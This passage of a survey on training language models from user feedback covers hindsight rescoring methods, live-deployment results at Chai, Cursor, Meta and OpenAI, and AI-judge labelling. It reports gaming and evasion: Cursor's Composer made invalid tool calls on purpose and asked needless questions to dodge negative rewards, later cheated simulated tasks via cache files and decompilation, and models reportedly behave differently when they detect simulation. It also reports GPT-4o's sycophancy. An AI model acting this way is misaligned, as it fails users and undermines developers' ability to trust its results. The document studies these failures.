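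*DRIFT* raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7 after two rounds of training on about 11,000 complaints. Complaint-based answers had hurt Liu and colleagues' models on the same benchmark. Those models learned to copy the rewritten answers, whereas *DRIFT* trains on the contrast between a new answer and the original one. RLHI also worked better with pairs of answers than with copying. A rival method, which used satisfying answers from the log as fixed preferred answers, lowered the WildBench score to 37.9.

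On AlpacaEval 2.0, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after correcting for answer length. Training on the 491 starting pairs alone had already raised the corrected rate to 42.1%. When Wang and colleagues added thousands more complaints, the answers got longer but the corrected rate rose by only another 0.6 points.

### Rescoring the answer in hindsight

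A rewrite differs from the original in many ways that the user never mentioned, and DPO trains on all of them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by scoring the original answer instead of writing a new one. They use the same model to score it twice, once with the original prompt and once with the user's next message added. They call the method self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), because the model with the user's message acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

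The raw material is a triple (x, y, o): the conversation up to and including the request, the answer, and the user's next message. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the token y_i in position i, with y_<i standing for all the tokens before it, the method computes

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i).

This is the token-level advantage. It is positive if the token is more likely with the user's message in the prompt than without it, and negative if it is less likely. The developer obtains the first term by inserting the message into the prompt, labeling it as a future user message and telling the model to use it as a guide.

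In the paper's example, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user then writes, "I said YES or NO only."

Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 70%, and gives it 75% when the complaint is added to its context. The advantage is log(0.75/0.70), or about +0.07, so training barely changes the probability of "YES". The comma after "YES" originally had a probability of 60%, but this drops to 3% with the complaint in context, because the complaint shows that the user wants one word and the model would usually stop there. The advantage is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, so training makes the comma much less likely at that point. The remaining words may receive smaller penalties, because the formula scores each word given the words before it. After "YES, water", the word "is" is a likely continuation whether or not the user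 wanted a one-word answer.

With KTO, a thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct "YES". SDPO puts most of the penalty on the token where the answer went wrong, and it doesn't need anyone to write the ideal reply.

There are two ways to turn the advantages into an update. In the policy-gradient version, training raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, which stays fixed during the step. The distillation version covers every token the model could have chosen at each position, and minimises the KL divergence from the ordinary model's probabilities to those of the informed model, which also stay fixed. Both versions give the same update on average if the answer comes from the current model. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the policy-gradient version because it is simpler.

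Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove, under assumptions they call idealised, that the advantage of a whole answer, averaged over the user's possible replies, equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. One assumption is that the model treats the reply as evidence about which answer came before it. In the example, this would make training favour the long answer, since users are more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a long answer than after a bare "YES". The method presumably works because the prompt presents the reply as guidance. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof.

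These experiments used WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users had reacted to the answers. About 14,000 conversations contained a follow-up message and yielded about 50,000 triples. The table gives scores before and after training. The AlpacaEval score is a length-corrected win rate, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, ArenaHard contains difficult requests, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

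| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and coding | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

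Qwen3-4B had the only clear decline, from 9.0 to 7.8 on ArenaHard's mathematics and coding requests, but it also made the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-up messages less reliably, which would make the signal unstable. Most of the other changes are under two points, and the results have no margins of error, so the small gains for the Olmo models are weak evidence.

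When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from imitating those answers.

SDPO also needs no program to decide which messages contain feedback, which the detectors in the previous section did badly. When a user follows a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the message is irrelevant to how the email should be written, so the two sets of probabilities hardly differ and the update is close to zero. The researchers illustrated this with a handful of examples. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen at random. Its AlpacaEval score still rose from 49.3 to 50.7, but its score for mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Irrelevant messages therefore do some harm, or at least dilute the useful ones.

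### Why old logs bias the update

SDPO's mathematics assumes on-policy data, but the answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the models in training were Qwen and Olmo.

Training on an answer adjusts the model's choice of next token at each point in that answer. The old model wrote the logged answers, so training on them adjusts choices only at points the old model reached. For example, if the old model opened many replies with a disclaimer about being a language model and users complained, training on the log teaches the new model to avoid an opening it may never use, and how to continue after it. If the new model has a different bad habit, such as ending every reply with an unnecessary question, the log contains few complaints that could correct it, because the old model rarely did this.

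In principle, a developer could correct the mismatch by giving more weight to logged text that the new model is likely to write. But this requires the probabilities that the old model assigned to its tokens, which the logs do not contain.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, derived a limit on the error from using logged data instead of on-policy data in a variant of SDPO. The error is the difference between the logged update and the on-policy update, and it is at most 2G · D. G is the largest possible update from any one partial answer. D is the total variation distance between the partial answers in the log and those the current model would produce, which is 0 if the two collections are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.1, the error is at most a fifth of G. At a distance of 1, it can reach 2G, which allows the logged update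 to point in the opposite direction to the on-policy update.

This limit is a reason to train on recent answers from the same model, as the coding tool Cursor does with its live training loop. Training on old logs requires a compromise. RLHI regenerated the answers with the new model, but the complaints then no longer matched them. SDPO and *DRIFT* kept the original answers with their complaints, so the models learned from another model's mistakes. A model has to be deployed to collect real reactions to its own answers. Neither Kleine Buening's team nor Li's used real users to compare training on logs with on-policy training, so it is unknown how much the bias matters in practice.

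### Scoring an agent by what happens next

An AI agent carries out tasks by running commands and using other software, so it gets feedback from that software as well as from its user. For example, a command returns an error, a test passes, or a window opens on the screen. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of feedback to train an agent while it is in use. The paper demonstrates the system on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers.

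After each action, an AI judge reads the action and its result and votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward for that step. The judge also checks the result for a useful correction, such as a user writing "you should have checked the file first", which it can shorten into a hint. As in SDPO, the system then compares the probabilities of the agent's tokens with and without the hint. The final update adds the two signals. Almost every step gets a reward, and the rarer hints add detail that the reward lacks.

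Hints can destabilise training by changing some probabilities drastically. If the judge proposes several hints, the system picks the one that changes the model's most likely next tokens the least. It also caps the size of each change in log-probability. With the cap at 1, as in the personal-agent tests, the comma in the "YES or NO" example would count as −1 instead of −3.

The tests used language models to play a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. Each had a simple preference, such as grading comments of at least 100 tokens. The researchers counted the sessions it took until the agent's first reply met that preference three times in a row. Training one agent for all three users took an average of 10.3 sessions with both scores and hints, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Two systems that store notes about users and leave the model unchanged took 14.5 and 14.9. When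 each user had a separate agent, training took 15.0 sessions and both note-taking systems took 15.1. A developer with only one user could therefore do about as well without retraining.

Scoring each step may be more useful on long tasks, where a reward at the end doesn't show which actions helped. For agents that call external tools, adding step scores to the final result raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25. For agents that operate a graphical interface, it raised performance from 0.31 to 0.33, measured on tasks from the training set.

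The method assumes that the next state shows whether the last action was sensible. This is often true, but an agent that runs a command to check whether a file exists may learn something useful from an error message. A judge that sees only the command and the error may vote the command down.

### Should all feedback lead to an update?

A model that interprets a complaint correctly can still apply it too broadly. Li and colleagues split each user message into separate points and label each one as a Fix, a Spec or a Null. A Fix is something that any fully valid answer to the original request had to include, like the correction of a factual error. A Spec is a refinement that suits some situations but that a valid answer could have left out. The vegan version of the pasta recipe in the previous section would be a Spec. A Null gives no usable direction because it is vague, unrelated or in conflict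 with the request.

In a sample of real chats, Qwen3-8B, one of the two models in the study, classified about 19% of the points as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. The other model, Ministral3-14B, produced almost the same proportions. By this standard, only about a fifth of what users say after an answer justifies changing the model's default behaviour. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a much larger share applied to everyone, but they classified whole complaints that had already passed a detector.

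Li and colleagues' system, SLIFT, handles the categories separately. A generalist model learns from Fixes through hindsight rescoring, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. A specialist model learns from Specs. It reads each new request and the generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or outputs what to add. If there is something to add, the generalist revises the answer once. Nulls have no effect on training.

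This study also provides the fairest comparison between methods, because it applied them to the same two models and the same data. The data came from MemoryBench, a test of learning from feedback in which a language model plays the user. Scores are averages on new requests, and higher is better.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Copying rewritten answers | 48.6 | 49.3 |
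| DPO on rewritten and original answers | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| SDPO | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, generalist only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT, complete | 55.9 | 53.2 |

SDPO's gain on Qwen3-8B is about the size of the variation between runs, and it made Ministral3-14B slightly worse. The complete SLIFT system makes a second pass over some answers, so the generalist alone is a fairer comparison with SDPO. It still beat SDPO by 2.3 and 2.7 points, despite learning from less feedback because it discarded the Specs and Nulls. The penalty for drifting may account for part of the difference. On Ministral3-14B, sending Specs to the generalist as well gave 51.1, slightly worse than ignoring them.

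The poor result for DPO does not refute RLHI or *DRIFT*, even though all three use rewritten answers. The DPO baseline had no reward-model filter like RLHI's and no repeated rounds like *DRIFT*'s. It also ran for eight epochs to SDPO's two, at a learning rate 250 times as high. The separate papers can't show which method is better either, because their models had different starting scores. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, RLHI raised its model's score by 14 points from 20.9, while SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's by less than 3 from 49.3.

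MemoryBench's simulated users are also unusually helpful. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, specific, supported by the answer and possible to act on. It met all these conditions in 97.0% of simulated tasks but only 50.4% of real ones, and matching the task types barely narrowed the difference. The tests of coactive learning and OpenClaw-RL also relied on simulated users, so their results may not carry over fully to real ones. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral3-14B on real chats, the generalist improved by 1.4 points on IFEval and 0.5 on AlpacaEval. The specialist added another 2.4 and 2.1 points while changing fewer than one answer in seven.

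## What happened when products were trained on user reactions?

Simulated users give clearer feedback than real ones, so the best evidence on training with user reactions comes from products with customers. Several companies have published results from A/B tests, which randomly assign some users to a new model and others to the old one. The companies choose what to disclose, and some say much more than others about what went wrong.

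| Product | User signal | Role in training | Measured in live tests | Side effects disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's companion chatbots (2023) | Continuing the chat, asking for a new reply, star ratings | Trains a reward model that picks among candidate replies | Conversation length, users who return | None |
| Cursor Tab (2025) | Accepting or rejecting a code suggestion | Direct reward | Acceptance rate | None |
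| ChatGPT with GPT-4o (April 2025) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | One of several rewards | Ratings, comparisons, usage | Flattery, then withdrawal |
| Meta AI (2025) | Heart reactions | Trains one of three reward models | Heart reactions | Needless goodbyes, less helpful answers |
| Cursor Composer (March 2026) | Responses to a coding agent's work | Direct reward | Edits kept, complaints, speed | Broken commands, needless questions |
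| Meta's AI characters (disclosed March 2026) | Continuing the chat, thumbs-up | Selects training examples | Engagement | One over-optimised version |

### Chai and the length of a conversation

Chai runs an app in which chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make those chatbots more engaging without paying anyone to rate replies. They labelled logged replies automatically. Under one scheme, a reply was good if the user sent at least one or two more messages after it. Under another, it was good if the user did not press the button to get a different reply. They then trained a small reward model to predict the label.

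Chai used the reward model to choose which of the chatbot's four candidate replies to show after each message, not to update the chatbot. This limits reward hacking, because the system can only select replies the chatbot might have written anyway. Even so, conversations became up to 70% longer. Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while making the model ten times larger added only 5.

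A 30-day test compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back, possibly because people also keep writing when they are struggling to get a reply they like. The day-30 figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the combined reward's lead over the second reward may be due to chance.

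Star ratings were less useful because users gave the top score, four stars, 84% of the time. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length. One that predicted ratings of three stars or more lengthened conversations by about 10%, which suggests that a low rating is more informative than a high one.

Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the goal and did not measure whether longer conversations were good for users. They also found that a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a live test measures a model's speed as well as the quality of its writing.

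### Cursor Tab and the decision to stay silent

Cursor is a code editor. Its Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has far more feedback than a chatbot with a thumbs button. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and the next edit is sometimes impossible to guess, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

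One solution is a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had one in 2022 that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they built the decision into the model through its reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If p is the probability that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

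0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward is above zero only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so the best policy is to make a suggestion in those cases and otherwise stay silent. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. If acceptance adds a to the reward and rejection subtracts b, the threshold is b/(a + b), so setting a equal to b gives a threshold of 50%. Training only has to teach the model which suggestions have a positive average reward, so the model never has to state p.

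Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. The training method needs on-policy data, so before each update Cursor spends 1.5 to 2 hours releasing the latest version to users and collecting their responses.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. Cursor has not published the acceptance rate, but if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The acceptance rate does not measure whether the code was correct or whether the programmer later deleted it.

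### Cursor Composer and its two exploits

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Most of its training takes place in simulations. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that imitate real sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code. But a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor also trains the agent on its users' responses.

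Cursor begins each cycle with billions of tokens from user sessions with the current version of its model. It converts what users did into rewards, updates the model and runs tests to check that the model has not become worse at something else. If the model passes, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data is on-policy.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor compares versions of the software around its models using a similar measure, the "Keep Rate", which is the share of an agent's changes still in the code after fixed intervals. Keeping code is a better sign of quality than accepting it, because the programmer has had time to run it. The gains in the A/B test are small, and Cursor published no margins of error. Latency also fell by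 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in complaints, since a one-second delay was enough to shorten conversations at Chai.

Live training also taught Composer two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent uses to open a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, so the example was discarded and it avoided the risk of a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

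In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so code it never wrote could not count against it. This was harder to spot because a good agent does ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward penalised asking too often, and without a fix, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

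Both exploits follow from the same reward arithmetic as Cursor Tab. With the rewards in the simplified example, attempting an edit that has a 10% chance of success scores -0.15 on average, so any action that always scores 0 is better. Cursor deliberately let Tab score 0 by staying silent, because silence is often the right choice for an autocomplete tool. Composer found other ways to score 0 that nobody had intended, and an agent fails its user when it avoids the task it was given.

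### What Meta got for its hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on these hearts, a method called RLUF. Meta chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts were more closely correlated with whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of first-day answers that a person hearted was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still being active were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to add hearts and to return.

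The reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that the latest answer will receive a heart, based on up to ten turns of conversation. Meta trained it on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because very few would have had hearts at the natural rate. When tested on pairs of later answers, one with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

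The researchers then checked whether the scores predicted live results. Ten earlier versions of Meta's model answered the same 10,000 prompts, and their average P[Love] scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each version had produced in an A/B test. Meta could therefore use the score to screen new models before release. But it had not trained any of the ten directly on hearts, so the correlation might weaken once models were trained to raise the score.

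For that step, Meta combined P[Love] with two reward models trained on the judgements of hired annotators, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
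| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Relative change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means a million messages received about 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. With every version, more than 99.8% of messages received no heart, so the test provides little evidence of what most users thought of most answers.

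The smaller gain, 9.7%, is also less certain than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, but that calculation treats every message as independent. Meta randomly assigned users, not messages, and one enthusiastic user can add many hearts, so the true margins of error are probably wider. The 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant if its margins were about 8% wider, while the 28% gain would stay significant unless its margins were three times as wide.

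Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores can be interpreted. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 points implies that annotators would prefer the baseline about 52% of the time, and the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies about 56%. The average loss is modest, but it may be concentrated in certain kinds of request.

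Training on hearts made the answers more cheerful and added exclamation marks, but left their length almost the same. The biggest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation. Users often add a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned to say goodbye even to people who were not leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

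But the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" kept getting hearts at twice the average rate, the extra goodbyes would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. It is hard to say whether this was an improvement. Users may have enjoyed the warmth, but the published A/B results count hearts and do not show whether more people came back, which was Meta's reason for choosing hearts.

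Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the share of answers containing "bye" had already almost tripled in the moderate version. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a pleasant goodbye can't make up for an unhelpful answer.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, added details from current and former employees. Together they give this sequence:

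- **Late March:** OpenAI released an earlier update, known internally as GG.
- **April:** OpenAI tested a handful of candidates for the next update on some of its users. They preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and staff set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Managers decided to release it.
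- **24–25 April (Thursday and Friday):** HH went out to all users, and complaints about flattery began at once.
- **27 April (Sunday):** OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem.
- **28 April (Monday):** OpenAI began to restore GG, which took about 24 hours.
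- **29 April:** OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".
- **2 May:** OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) disclosed that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

HH did well on most of OpenAI's checks. The offline tests covered mathematics, coding, general chat and safety, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B tests tracked thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how often people used the product. These measures, like the new reward, reflect what users like in the short term. If people enjoy flattery, a model that learns to flatter will do well both in training and in the A/B test. A larger test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result. The expert testers instead judged how the model ought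 to behave, but they reported their objections as impressions, without numbers.

OpenAI's explanation of how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy is plausible. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

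OpenAI was more cautious in public, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may each have contributed. It has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward, which would settle the matter. Its first statement also described thumbs data as a normal part of training, so the problem may have been how much weight the signal received rather than its presence.

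The timing is another reason for doubt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. If the thumbs reward arrived only with the April update, it can't explain why the March version was sycophantic. The thumbs reward probably contributed, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause.

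A rise in daily use can't by itself show that a model is serving people well. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer.

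OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good, and to give more weight to expert testers. GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less likely to validate users. But the commercial pressure remained. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

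### Meta's characters

Meta has since disclosed a longer programme that gives user signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, which Meta measured by breadth (how regularly users engaged over a week) and depth (how much users engaged, counting only those who engaged at all). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the model they replaced, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

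The main reward came from hired annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the chat within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. It found the signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It used only the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up, and only to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues consider using such signals in reinforcement learning an unsolved problem.

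Annotators did not prevent over-optimisation. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9% when Meta released it. The new version also used far more emojis. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, had scored it higher only 43.7% of the time, and Meta now treats such a conflict between the two reward models as a warning. Meta also aims for a win rate of about 60%, and no higher than 65%, because it thinks a higher figure probably reflects errors in the reward model. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again.

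The programme also provides rare evidence from real users on the value of fresh data. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The first produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the second. Both models wrote new answers during training, so the comparison measures only the effect of older prompts. Training on old answers as well might widen the gap.

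Like Chai, Meta tried to increase engagement and succeeded. Its main measures of reply quality covered problems such as preachiness, needless refusals and failures to follow instructions, but not sycophancy. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, and for many conversations it probably was, but the share would also have risen if the characters had become more flattering.

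### Are real users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people who are trying to get work done will notice the cheating, so each exploit shows developers a problem to fix.

Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes detect when they are in a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use in production. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the two settings.

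Composer's own exploits are weaker support, because neither of them worked by fooling users. A user whose agent issued a broken command may well have been annoyed, but Cursor's software discarded the example before the annoyance could affect training. Cursor discovered the problem of needless questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code. Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, reports that the company's monitoring tools caught the model cheating on simulated tasks that required it to rebuild deleted code. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface.

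The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. This is roughly true for code, since a programmer who keeps a bad edit will probably have to deal with the consequences. A person who asks a chatbot for advice or reassurance has no comparable test of the answer. The people who tried HH preferred it and came back more often, which OpenAI's measures counted as success. Other users recognized the flattery within a day or two of the full release, but they complained publicly, and public complaints were not part of the reward.

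Coding may also become harder to judge. Composer's users now respond within about an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours. Users would then react less often, but to finished work. Seeing finished work should make it harder for an agent to earn a good reward by avoiding the task, but users who see only the result may miss shortcuts the agent took along the way.

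## How well can an AI judge replace human raters?

Training on user reactions requires showing users the answers. An AI judge can assess answers that no user should see, and this was first applied to harmful ones. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harm without asking people which answers were harmful. The paper introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the preferences that human raters supply in RLHF.

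### From written principles to a reward

Constitutional AI begins with a constitution, a short list of principles in plain English. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 for each stage of training. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi network and the model explains how. The developers show the model its answer and a randomly chosen principle, and ask it to critique the answer. Its critique might be that breaking into a network is illegal. The model then rewrites its answer to address the critique, and the cycle can repeat with other principles. Finally, the developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers alone, so that it learns to give the better answer at the first attempt.

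In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. The judge compares answers only for harmlessness, while human raters still supply the comparisons for helpfulness. A single reward model learns from both, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that, because the experiment mixed the two kinds of feedback, it left open whether AI feedback works as well as human feedback.

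The developers' own judging step is simpler. The judge's prompt contains instructions, the request and two numbered answers, and ends with "Preferred Response=". The next token should be "1" or "2", so the developers take the probability of each and rescale the two to add up to 100%.

Judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears, so Lee and colleagues put every pair to the judge twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. Take the request for a Python function that removes duplicate lines, with a short correct function competing against the same function buried in a lecture. If the judge gives the short function 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 60%. The reward model then trains on

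−0.6 · log σ(d) − 0.4 · log σ(−d),

where d is the short function's reward minus the other's. This penalty is smallest when d is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developers had recorded only that the short function won, the penalty would keep falling as d grew, and the reward model would end up far surer than the judge was. Averaging can't rescue a very biased judge, though. One that gives 90% to whichever answer comes first will always average 50%, which removes the bias and leaves no information.

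Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing raised its agreement with human raters on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help, and when the prompt already had detailed instructions, adding eight examples cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. After reasoning its way to an answer, a judge also tends to put nearly all the probability on it, which is why Bai and colleagues, in earlier work, limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

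A developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it, so a judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 produces 7.4. They then rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. This method takes more compute during training, because the judge has to read every answer the policy writes, but it avoids the problem of an ordinary reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes.

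However, scoring answers and comparing them directly can produce different preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that, for both human and AI annotators, the ratings given to a pair of answers disagreed with a direct ranking of the same pair 60% of the time. A developer who switches from one method to the other may therefore be training on different preferences.

### AI labels against human labels

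Lee and colleagues at Google ran the comparison missing from *Constitutional AI*. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts, to be helpful in conversation and to be harmless in conversation. For each task, one reward model learned from existing human comparisons and another from labels that the largest PaLM 2 gave to the same data. People then compared the trained models with a baseline trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

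| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a judge the size of the policy, preferred to baseline | 68% | – |
| Direct scoring by a judge the size of the policy, preferred to baseline | 74% | 66% |

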